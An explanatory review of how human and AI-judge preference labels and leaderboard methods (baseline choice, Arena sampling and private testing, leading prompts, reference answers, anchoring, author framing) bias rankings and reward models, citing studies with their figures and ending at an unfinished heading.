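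Bojar and colleagues also found seemingly contradictory results for two Czech systems. CU-TECTO ranked above CU-BOJAR in 37 of their 81 direct comparisons and below it in 29, but CU-BOJAR had the higher official score, 65.6% to 60.1%. This could have happened because the two systems were compared with different opponents, or by chance. When six people compared the two systems again on 63 of the same sentences, they chose CU-BOJAR 125 times and CU-TECTO 118 times, so people may not clearly prefer either one.

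Counting ties as successes also skewed the scores, because nearly identical entries tie with one another, which raises all their scores. In preliminary results from the 2011 contest, four systems of similar design outscored CU-TECTO when ties counted as successes, but scored below it when only outright wins counted. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out of the score and including the professional translation less often.

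Annotators may also have influenced which comparisons the organisers collected. In the English–Czech contest, the systems with the most judgements tended to have the lowest scores (a correlation of −0.558). Annotators could skip tasks, and Bojar and colleagues suspected that some preferred sets with an obviously bad translation because these were easier to rank. They couldn't confirm this, and the overall correlation was close to zero. Any project that lets raters skip difficult pairs could likewise collect fewer votes on pairs of similar quality.

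### Choosing one baseline

Ranking 20 models by comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons for each prompt, so many automatic evaluations compare each model with a single baseline instead. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, uses GPT-4-Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the baseline matters. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pairing of 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, showing it each pair in both orders. They then made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline.

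Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. Between any two lists, an average of 61% kept their rank. These figures may overstate the instability, because a model that climbs from last place to first moves each of the other 19 down by one. Still, a developer who saw the results before choosing the baseline could often pick one that gave their model a better rank.

Some of the judge's preferences formed cycles, in which it preferred model A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's on the same prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened in about 4% of cases when the three models differed clearly in strength and in 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whether or not the models were similar. The cycles arose partly because the judges favoured answers in certain positions, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on prompts where the order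 did not change its choices.

The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Consistent judgements would have GPT-4-Turbo also beating Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Differences of this size can change the order of closely matched models when the baseline changes.

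Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. This raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4% and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Both comparisons used win rates corrected for answer length. That correction had a much larger effect than the tournament, raising AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. This is partly expected because the researchers used a version of the Arena ranking that also adjusts for style.

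Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking is a cheaper alternative to the full tournament. It matches a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength and updates the estimate after each result. A new model needs five matches to join a leaderboard of 20 models, and the resulting rankings were almost as close to Arena's as those from the full tournament.

The judges in that experiment are now old, but Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found a similar problem with newer ones. They used 22 models as baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they used Kendall's correlation to measure how closely the ranking produced with each baseline matched the ranking from a full tournament.

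| Baseline | Position among the 22 models | Match with the full tournament |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 0.957 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 0.827 |

A very strong baseline makes many comparisons uninformative, because a prompt on which every model loses to it doesn't show which of those models is better. OpenAI's o3, used as the baseline, beat all its opponents on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The researchers estimate that with o3 as the baseline, it would take about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the test contains, to distinguish two models when one wins 55% of the prompts on which their results differ.

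This is mostly a loss of precision, which more prompts could fix, but they would not remove the inconsistencies that Xu and colleagues found. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline of middling strength for large leaderboards and direct comparisons for three models or fewer. A developer who wants to know whether a new version improves on the last one can also use the last one as the baseline.

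### Unequal sampling and private tests on Arena

Arena has no fixed baseline, but its operators decide which models to compare and how often. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million votes and 243 models from the site, then called Chatbot Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

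*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some models appeared in Arena's comparisons far more often than others. On its busiest day, the most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the most frequently shown model from Reka, a smaller company. Under a Bradley–Terry fit, this imbalance should mostly make the scores of rarely shown models less precise. It also gave the larger companies more data on what visitors ask and prefer, which they could use to train their next models.

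Retiring models can skew scores more. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. Meanwhile, the mix of visitors' prompts kept changing. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of prompt. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second, which became more common halfway through. Retiring D at that point left it too low in the final ranking and B too high. Because the researchers chose these win rates, the simulation shows how retirement could distort a ranking but not how much it distorted Arena's. They also warn that if retirements split the models into groups with no direct or indirect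 comparisons between them, the votes cannot place the groups on a common scale.

The most prominent complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was about private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, one provider with 27 private versions then released a model that took second place.

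Picking the best score introduces bias even if the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

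LMArena, which runs Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. Each margin was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is within ordinary chance variation. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's score by 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

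LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This estimate covers only the luck in the winning score. Some versions really are better than others, and LMArena considers it good that developers can identify them. New votes won't remove the gain from choosing a better version, because visitors do prefer that version. That gain still affects how readers should interpret the ranking, since a company that picks the best of 27 versions has an advantage over one that enters a single version, even if their models are equally good on average.

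LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It did, however, criticise Meta, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), for not making it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The score therefore did not measure the model that people could download.

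The site has since changed several of its rules. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, models with higher or less certain scores appeared more often. Under the April 2026 policy of the site, now called Arena, sampling is "typically uniform", but new and leading models appear more often. In that policy, the operators commit to sharing only portions of the site's data. Arena also now gives each model a range of possible ranks alongside its exact position.

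Developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the developer didn't use the new votes to choose the version.

Arena also reweights votes when it calculates scores, and claims that this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. That claim seems too strong. Reweighting can stop a common pairing from dominating the result, as the A–B pairing did in the cycle above, but it can't replace missing votes, such as those on a retired model's answers to new kinds of prompt.

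### Near-copies in training data

The mix of responses in a training set can change the reward model in the same way. Suppose the dataset with the cycle of A, B and C now includes eight near-copies of B. A beats all of them and C loses to all of them, so a Bradley–Terry fit that began with a three-way tie would put A first and C last, even though no rater has changed their mind about any pair.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-duplicate responses can significantly change the scores a reward model learns when it is fitted by the standard method. They propose giving less weight to responses that are similar to others, so that eight near-copies don't count as eight separate responses. Their guarantee is mathematical, and a developer would still need a good way to measure similarity between texts.

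### When quality always comes with something else

Training pairs can also be badly chosen even if raters judge each one perfectly. In the table below, every label is correct:

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate, long, from model X | Inaccurate, short, from model Y |
| 2 | Accurate, long, from model X | Inaccurate, short, from model Y |
| 3 | Accurate, short, from model Y | Inaccurate, long, from model X |
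| 4 | Clear, with an invented source | Rambling, with an invented source |

Pairs 1 and 2 fit three rules equally well: prefer accurate answers, prefer long answers, or prefer whatever sounds like model X. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not show which rule the raters followed, and a reward model could learn any of the three. Pair 3 shows whether the raters followed accuracy, because its less accurate answer is longer and sounds like model X.

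A developer can easily create a dataset that mixes up quality and style by accident. Pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one is a simple way to get clear winners, but the strong model may also write longer answers and use more bullet points. Only the pairs in which the strong model makes a mistake would separate quality from style, and there may be few of them.

Public datasets show partial imbalances of this kind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several well-known open reward models. When only one of two responses had a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used a lot of jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

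A list may make an answer more helpful, so these figures don't show that the labels are wrong. When the researchers rewrote answers as lists in a separate test, people's preferences for the lists mostly matched those of the reward models. In about a third of the pairs with only one structured response, the unstructured one is labelled as better, so the data contain examples that could separate structure from quality. The size of an imbalance is a poor guide to how much harm it will do, since the reward models disagreed with people much more about jargon even though the imbalance in the data was smaller.

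The length gap between chosen and rejected responses varies across datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's public preference data, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Even a small average difference could hide larger ones within topics. If longer answers always won on science questions and shorter ones always won on requests for advice, the two patterns could cancel out in the average, but it would still be impossible to separate the effect of length from that of quality within each topic.

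Balancing the data by length does not fully solve the problem either, because users sometimes need detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and others in which this balancing made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer for good reason.

### When every candidate has the same fault

Pair 4 has a different problem. Both answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and the rater correctly chooses the clearer one. Suppose the reward model takes *w* points off any answer with an invented source. The gap between the two scores is then:

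(clarity of chosen − *w*) − (clarity of rejected − *w*) = clarity of chosen − clarity of rejected

When both answers in a pair invent a source, the penalty *w* cancels out, so the label fits equally well whether *w* is 0 or 100. If every candidate in the dataset invents a source, no label can teach the reward model that this is bad. Ranking nine answers instead of two doesn't help if all nine have the fault. The developer needs at least some pairs in which only one answer invents a source.

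When candidate answers are too similar, preference labels can fail to reveal people's values as well as models' mistakes. Suppose a user asks whether to leave their parents' town for a better job, and all four candidate answers stress personal ambition. A rater who puts family duty first cannot record that preference and can only choose the best-written answer.

Taking answers from several models does not guarantee enough variety among them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that different models' answers were so alike that standard training methods were poor at learning how people's preferences differ, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. Prompting a model to produce contrasting answers considerably improved the methods' ability to learn these differences. The researchers used this approach to collect a public dataset, Community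 Alignment.

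## Leading prompts and revealed answers in AI judges

The setup of a labelling task can bias an AI judge, even though the judge doesn't get tired or have a client to please. It gets its instructions, the criteria, any reference answer and the candidate responses in a single prompt, so most of the cues that can sway a human rater have a written equivalent.

| What can sway a rater | Counterpart in a judge's prompt |
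|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | The task description and criteria |
| Worked examples | Sample verdicts above the new responses |
| A reference answer | The same text, pasted into the prompt |
| A suggested label | A score or verdict left over from an earlier call |
| The name of a system | An author or model name beside a response |
| Other responses on the screen | Other responses in the same prompt |

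*TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistent AI judges, includes a typical prompt for comparing two responses. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists six criteria, including depth and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, and sets the format of the verdict. Detail usually takes more words, so the criteria conflict with the instruction to ignore length. A human rater could ask the organisers which takes priority, but an AI judge has to resolve the conflict without asking, and the label doesn't show how it did so.

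Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that more of the 2025 papers used AI judges than human evaluation. Fewer than 8% of papers validated their judges against people. AI judges also produce training data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a training stage in which an AI, rather than a person, uses written principles to choose the more harmless response.

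### Asking a question and its opposite

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 AI judges the same questions in positive and negative form, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. A consistent judge should say yes to one and no to the other.

The judges assessed the truthfulness of 1,000 answers, the toxicity of 1,000 texts and the grammar of 1,000 sentences. They also assessed 300 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with something prohibited.

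Suppose *yy* is the share of items on which a judge says yes to both forms, and *nn* is the share on which it says no to both. The two main measures are then:

- inconsistency = *yy* + *nn*
- acquiescence = (*yy* − *nn*) / 2

Acquiescence is the judge's share of yes answers minus 50%, because a consistent judge says yes half the time. If a judge says yes twice on 10 of 100 items and no twice on 4, its inconsistency is 14%. It said yes in 106 of 200 answers, or 53%, so its acquiescence is +3 percentage points.

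| Judge | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 |

A judge that tossed a coin would be inconsistent 50% of the time, so the smallest models did worse than chance. To see how much of the inconsistency was random, Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts. Its verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items, so the wording caused most of its 5.69% inconsistency rate.

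All the Llama judges leaned towards yes and all the OpenAI judges towards no. The formula implies that about four in five of GPT-5's contradictions came from answering no to both opposite questions, even though these leanings look small. If a developer used GPT-5 to count unsafe responses, the total would therefore depend partly on whether the prompt asked if each response was unsafe or if it was safe.

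### Why jailbreaks caused the most contradictions

Jailbreak detection had the highest average inconsistency, at about 25.5%, compared with 25.1% for truthfulness. The gap was wider among the four OpenAI judges, which averaged 9.8% on jailbreak detection and 7.2% on truthfulness.

This is probably because the jailbreak question is a matter of degree. The judge has to decide whether a response provided "actionable, concrete guidance" towards the prohibited goal, or avoided doing so, and the prompt doesn't define how concrete the guidance must be to count. In one case, GPT-5 assessed a description of a video game that glorified violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements, and also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description was generic.

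Each of these answers follows from the reason GPT-5 gave for it, so the model seems to have parsed the negative question correctly but applied a different standard of concreteness. That is closer to being led than to misreading the question. The developer could probably reduce the problem by defining "concrete" in a prompt like this, as a good guideline does for people.

Other results look more like trouble with negation. A judge that ignored the word "not" would give the same answer to a question and its negation. On a set with equal numbers of true and false answers, it would have 100% inconsistency and zero acquiescence. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B lean toward this pattern, though opposite biases on different tasks could also cancel out and produce it. Qwen 2.5 3B answered no to most questions.

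The experiment therefore shows that wording changes verdicts, but it cannot fully separate the effect of a leading question from the effect of a misunderstood one. Hwang and colleagues note that they tested only negation, not euphemism or other kinds of framing. In addition, most preference labels come from prompts that ask which response is better, and these contain no "not" to misread.

Simply rewording the instructions may do less harm. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) rephrased the instructions in a prompt for judging whether answers were correct and found no meaningful difference in the results.

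### Questions that name an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of leading questions, although its models answered questions rather than judging responses. The researchers wrote tens of thousands of variants of questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. One case came from someone who wanted to sue a national chain and didn't know whom to name in the claim. The correct category was "courts", so "Is this a courts question?" named the right answer and "Is this a consumer question?" named a wrong one.

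The multiple-choice questions used no negation, so trouble with "not" cannot explain the results. The nine open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, scored 55% to 62% on neutral questions, 70% to 90% when the question pointed to the right option, and 48% to 62% when it pointed to a wrong one.

The last range overstates the models' resistance because it averages results across different ways of pointing to an option. Some questions named the wrong option outright, while others were worded neutrally but came with a reason that favoured it.

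| Model | Question names a wrong option | Neutral question with a misleading reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 67.4% |

Naming a wrong answer in the question misled models far more than giving a weak reason for it, especially small models. Within each model family, the larger models were misled less. Schoch and colleagues warned about this kind of presupposition in questions for raters, and "Response A is more helpful, correct?" would probably lead a judge in the same way.

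Kim and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions in plain and negated forms. No model answered every version of any case correctly, but each case had more than 54 versions, and a single mistake was enough to fail. The models also weren't allowed to write out their reasoning before answering, and might have done better if they had been.

### References that help and references that mislead

Reference answers can make AI judges much more accurate. To measure this, Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, each taking about an hour to write and check. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect, and AI judges tried to reproduce the experts' verdicts.

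On the questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, agreement with the experts depended heavily on the reference.

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The judges did about as well with an irrelevant reference as with none. The harmful references looked right because the people who edited them kept the style and changed the reasoning or the final answer.

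A wrong reference also lowers good models' scores the most, because it can lead the judge to mark correct responses wrong, while most incorrect responses are still marked wrong. On the finance questions, the experts marked 68.1% of GPT-4o's responses correct and 35.0% of those from Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. A judge that always followed wrong references would score both models near zero, hiding this difference.

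Reference answers used in real evaluations can contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of those references faulty. Some gave the wrong answer, and others reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

A judge that writes its own reference is no more reliable when the question is too hard for it. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts in pairwise comparisons fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it relied on its own answers to questions it could not solve. However, a correct reference can make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

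Reference answers are easiest to use when the answer is a short fact. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes a grading prompt that bases the label on whether the correct answer, or a synonym, appears in the response. Its judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of single-answer questions. The judge mostly matches responses to the answer key, so its accuracy depends on the key. On open-ended questions, a reference answer could mislead a judge as easily as a human rater.

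### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Developers often send a response back for revision and then have a judge score the new version. If the prompt still includes the old score, that score can sway the judge, much as suggested labels swayed annotators in the experiments with people.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They saw each text in three conditions:

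- with no information about earlier attempts
- with a note saying that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so those scores carried no information about the text. They ran each combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

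| Judge | Change in score with the full note | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for all eight judges, and for seven of them the margin of error excluded zero. Bigger or more expensive models were not reliably more resistant. The drop was smallest for code reviews, averaging 0.047, and reached about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

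Telling the judge that an earlier attempt failed may make it stricter, whatever score that attempt received. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 almost always gave a score starting with 5 without the note and 4 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring in the usual sense would predict a lower score after 1.0 than after 3.9. On one summary, though, lower earlier scores did lead to lower new ones, so both kinds of influence seem possible.

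The researchers did not tell the judges that the earlier scores were random, and a real earlier score might contain useful information. But a developer who presents the new score as independent would still mislead readers.

### Whether warnings and reasoning help

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, using the summary from the previous test. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision notes. The other was an instruction to analyse each criterion before scoring.

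Neither remedy reduced the overall shift, which was −0.429 with the ordinary prompt, −0.457 with the warning and −0.633 with the step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the result, but the presence of the note still lowered it.

The warning worked better on a practical task for which people had already provided the correct labels. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 marketing messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. The researchers added a wrong earlier label to the prompt for 219 of these messages.

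| Prompt | Accuracy without an earlier label | Accuracy with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% |

An older classifier had mislabeled the other 222 messages. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The warning raised these figures to 29.7% and 22.5%, so seeing the old label still reduced corrections.

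A warning is therefore worth testing, but developers can't assume it works. As Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt. This is often easier with an AI judge than with a person, who may remember the previous version.

### Naming the author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

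Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater when no author was named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics. On the same topics, ratings dropped by 14.22 points for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.51 points could have been due to chance.

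In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge whether a view fits the stated author, not the view itself.

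The reported breakdown of agreement between models applies only to some attributed authors and topics. Attributing statements to an unspecified language model changed average ratings by less than one point. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese authors.

The ratings also measured agreement with opinions rather than response quality, so the author's nationality might matter less when a judge compares two explanations of autumn leaves. It could matter more in a dataset about politics or culture, especially if the prompt includes a profile of the user or writer. If the criterion does not depend on the author, the developer can leave the name out.

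### Principles written for an AI to apply

In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, an AI judge chooses between responses by applying a written principle. This principle replaces the instructions that human raters would receive.

When Anthropic asked members of the public to propose principles, people found it natural to discuss statements such as "The AI should not do X". The training method used principles of the form "Choose the response that is more X", so staff had to convert the public's statements, which the company acknowledges involved "some subjective mapping". Whoever rewrites a public principle can therefore change which responses the training rewards.

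Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, compared 185 principles, including some from Anthropic's constitution and some from psychology. They had a Llama 3 8B judge apply each principle to 1,800 conversations, then checked whether its choices matched people's.

Principles with positive wording, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", matched people's choices better than negative ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable". Principles about behaviour also did better than those about character traits. But a model trained on a set of principles followed the negative ones better than the positive ones. The best wording for choosing labels may therefore differ from the wording that the trained model follows most closely.

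The advantage of positive wording may also be specific to small judges. In Hwang's experiment, the similar Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory answers on 23.7% of items when the wording changed from positive to negative, compared with 8.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. "Least unreliable" contains two negatives, which may be hard for a small model to interpret.

Automatically rewriting principles is another source of error. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a language model to put the principles into a standard form and had to correct 11.5% of the results. One incorrect result was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which should have described the assistant as seeming like a friend.

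### One prompt behind every label

With an AI judge, a developer can test the same responses with twenty versions of a prompt in an afternoon, and the earlier versions won't affect the later judgments. Kapetanovic's team could repeat each condition hundreds of times, while the experiment that changed the question for people had nine participants per group. But more runs don't make the texts more varied, and the anchoring results come from only 20 texts.

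Human raters read instructions differently, and some barely read them at all, so a leading phrase affects only some of their labels. When a developer uses one AI judge and one prompt for a million labels, the same phrase is in the prompt for every judgement. This uniformity makes mistakes in the prompt more dangerous when nobody tests for them.

Krumdick and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs. Majority voting can make an error more common when most runs share it. If a faulty reference misleads a judge in 90% of runs, the majority vote of five independent runs will be wrong about 99% of the time.

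Another option is to average over several wordings of the prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls this a common but heuristic correction because it does not model the judge's reliability. Averaging works when the wordings err in different directions. If three prompts shift a response's win rate by +6, −4 and +1 points, the average shift is only +1 point. If all three contain the same wrong reference answer, averaging does not remove the error it causes.

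### Evidence on 2026 models

All the judges in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier, so the 5.69% inconsistency and the 0.706-point drop are not estimates for current models. The larger models in Hwang's and Kim's experiments generally did better, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But in the anchoring experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the newest judges, had the largest shift.

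In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) had three models from 2026 choose between a cautious and a less cautious action in 24 workplace decisions, such as whether to check something once more. Before some decisions, the models read a passage about things going well or going badly (defects or delays, for example).

| Model | Chose the less cautious action: no passage | After a negative passage | After a positive passage |
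|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |

These shifts are very large, but the decisions had no correct answer, and reading about delays might reasonably make someone more careful. The models also ran with reasoning turned off and were not judging responses. The results show that recent models can still be highly sensitive to surrounding text, but don't provide an error rate for preference labels.

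Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test on five open models, which had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 points, and criticism raised it by 17.1 points. If judges react the same way, criticizing a weak response could make it more likely to win, though the experiment did not test this.

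Remedies were again unreliable. A reminder to evaluate the passages critically reduced the effect of negative passages by about 37% in the open models but did not reduce the effect of positive passages. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B increased the shift after positive passages by 23.5 points. Its written reasoning sometimes described a passage as weak evidence but still used it to justify the decision.

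## What contaminated labels do to a reward model

When developers fit a reward model to thousands of labels, some labelling errors average out and others become part of the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula shows which outcome to expect from three kinds of error: labels that flip at random, a preference for whichever response comes first, and a bias towards one kind of answer.

### Labels that flip at random

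Suppose careful raters would prefer response a to response b with probability P, and each label then flips with probability e. Response a gets the label if raters choose it and the label survives, or if they choose b and the label flips:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If each label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, a higher true win rate always gives a higher observed win rate, and 50% stays at 50%. Random flips therefore don't change which response wins in the long run, but they shrink the gap between the scores. If one label in ten flips, a true gap of 0.5 looks like 0.40, and a gap of 2 looks like 1.42.

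Collecting more labels helps in this case because the ranking they converge on is correct. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free verdict. The relationship the researchers had predicted from theory still appeared, though slightly less cleanly than without noise. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

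### A preference for the first response

Suppose that raters favour whichever response they see first, as if its score were 1 point higher. If response a is better by 0.5, it wins 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 37.8% when it comes second. If a coin toss decides the order, its win rate averages 59.8%, instead of the 62.2% it would get without the bias.

Randomising the order makes the bias toward the first answer behave much like random flips. The better response still wins, because the bias favours it when it is shown first and its rival otherwise, so the two errors partly cancel. But if the software always showed a new model's answer second, a new model that was better by 0.5 would win only 37.8% of comparisons, no matter how many labels the organisers collected.

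### A push towards one kind of answer

A leading instruction favours a kind of answer, and answers of that kind keep the advantage wherever they appear. Let z be 1 for a concise answer and 0 for any other, and suppose that a remark about "padding" adds d to the score of every concise answer in raters' minds. The probability that a beats b becomes:

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b) + d(z(a) − z(b)))))

The terms inside regroup as (r(a) + dz(a)) − (r(b) + dz(b)). This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with r + dz in place of r, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will learn r + dz. The true reward r already includes whatever concision is worth to users, and d is what the instruction added on top of that.

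Without a push toward concision, a concise answer that is worse than its rival by 0.4 wins 40% of comparisons. A push of 0.8 turns the gap of −0.4 into +0.4, so the worse answer wins 60%. More labels would only make the estimate of that biased win rate more precise.

The order reverses whenever the push is larger than the true difference in quality. With a push of 0.8, an answer that is worse by 2 would still lose most comparisons, but its win rate would rise from 12% to 23%. Real instructions probably don't push equally hard on every prompt, so d is best understood as an average.

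Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a similar result for labels from an AI. They look at the error in the direction of each training step. For a developer who trains only on AI labels, the expected squared error is:

B² + σ²/N

B is the average bias that the AI's labels introduce, σ² measures how much the effect of one label varies, and N is the number of labels. If B is 0.1 and σ is 1, the error falls from 0.02 with 100 labels to 0.0101 with 10,000. A million labels would barely reduce it further, because the bias contributes 0.01 regardless of the number of labels. Frankel and colleagues propose correcting the AI's labels with a small set of human ones. Their method treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove a bias that people and the AI both picked up from the same instructions.

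### When only some labels are biased

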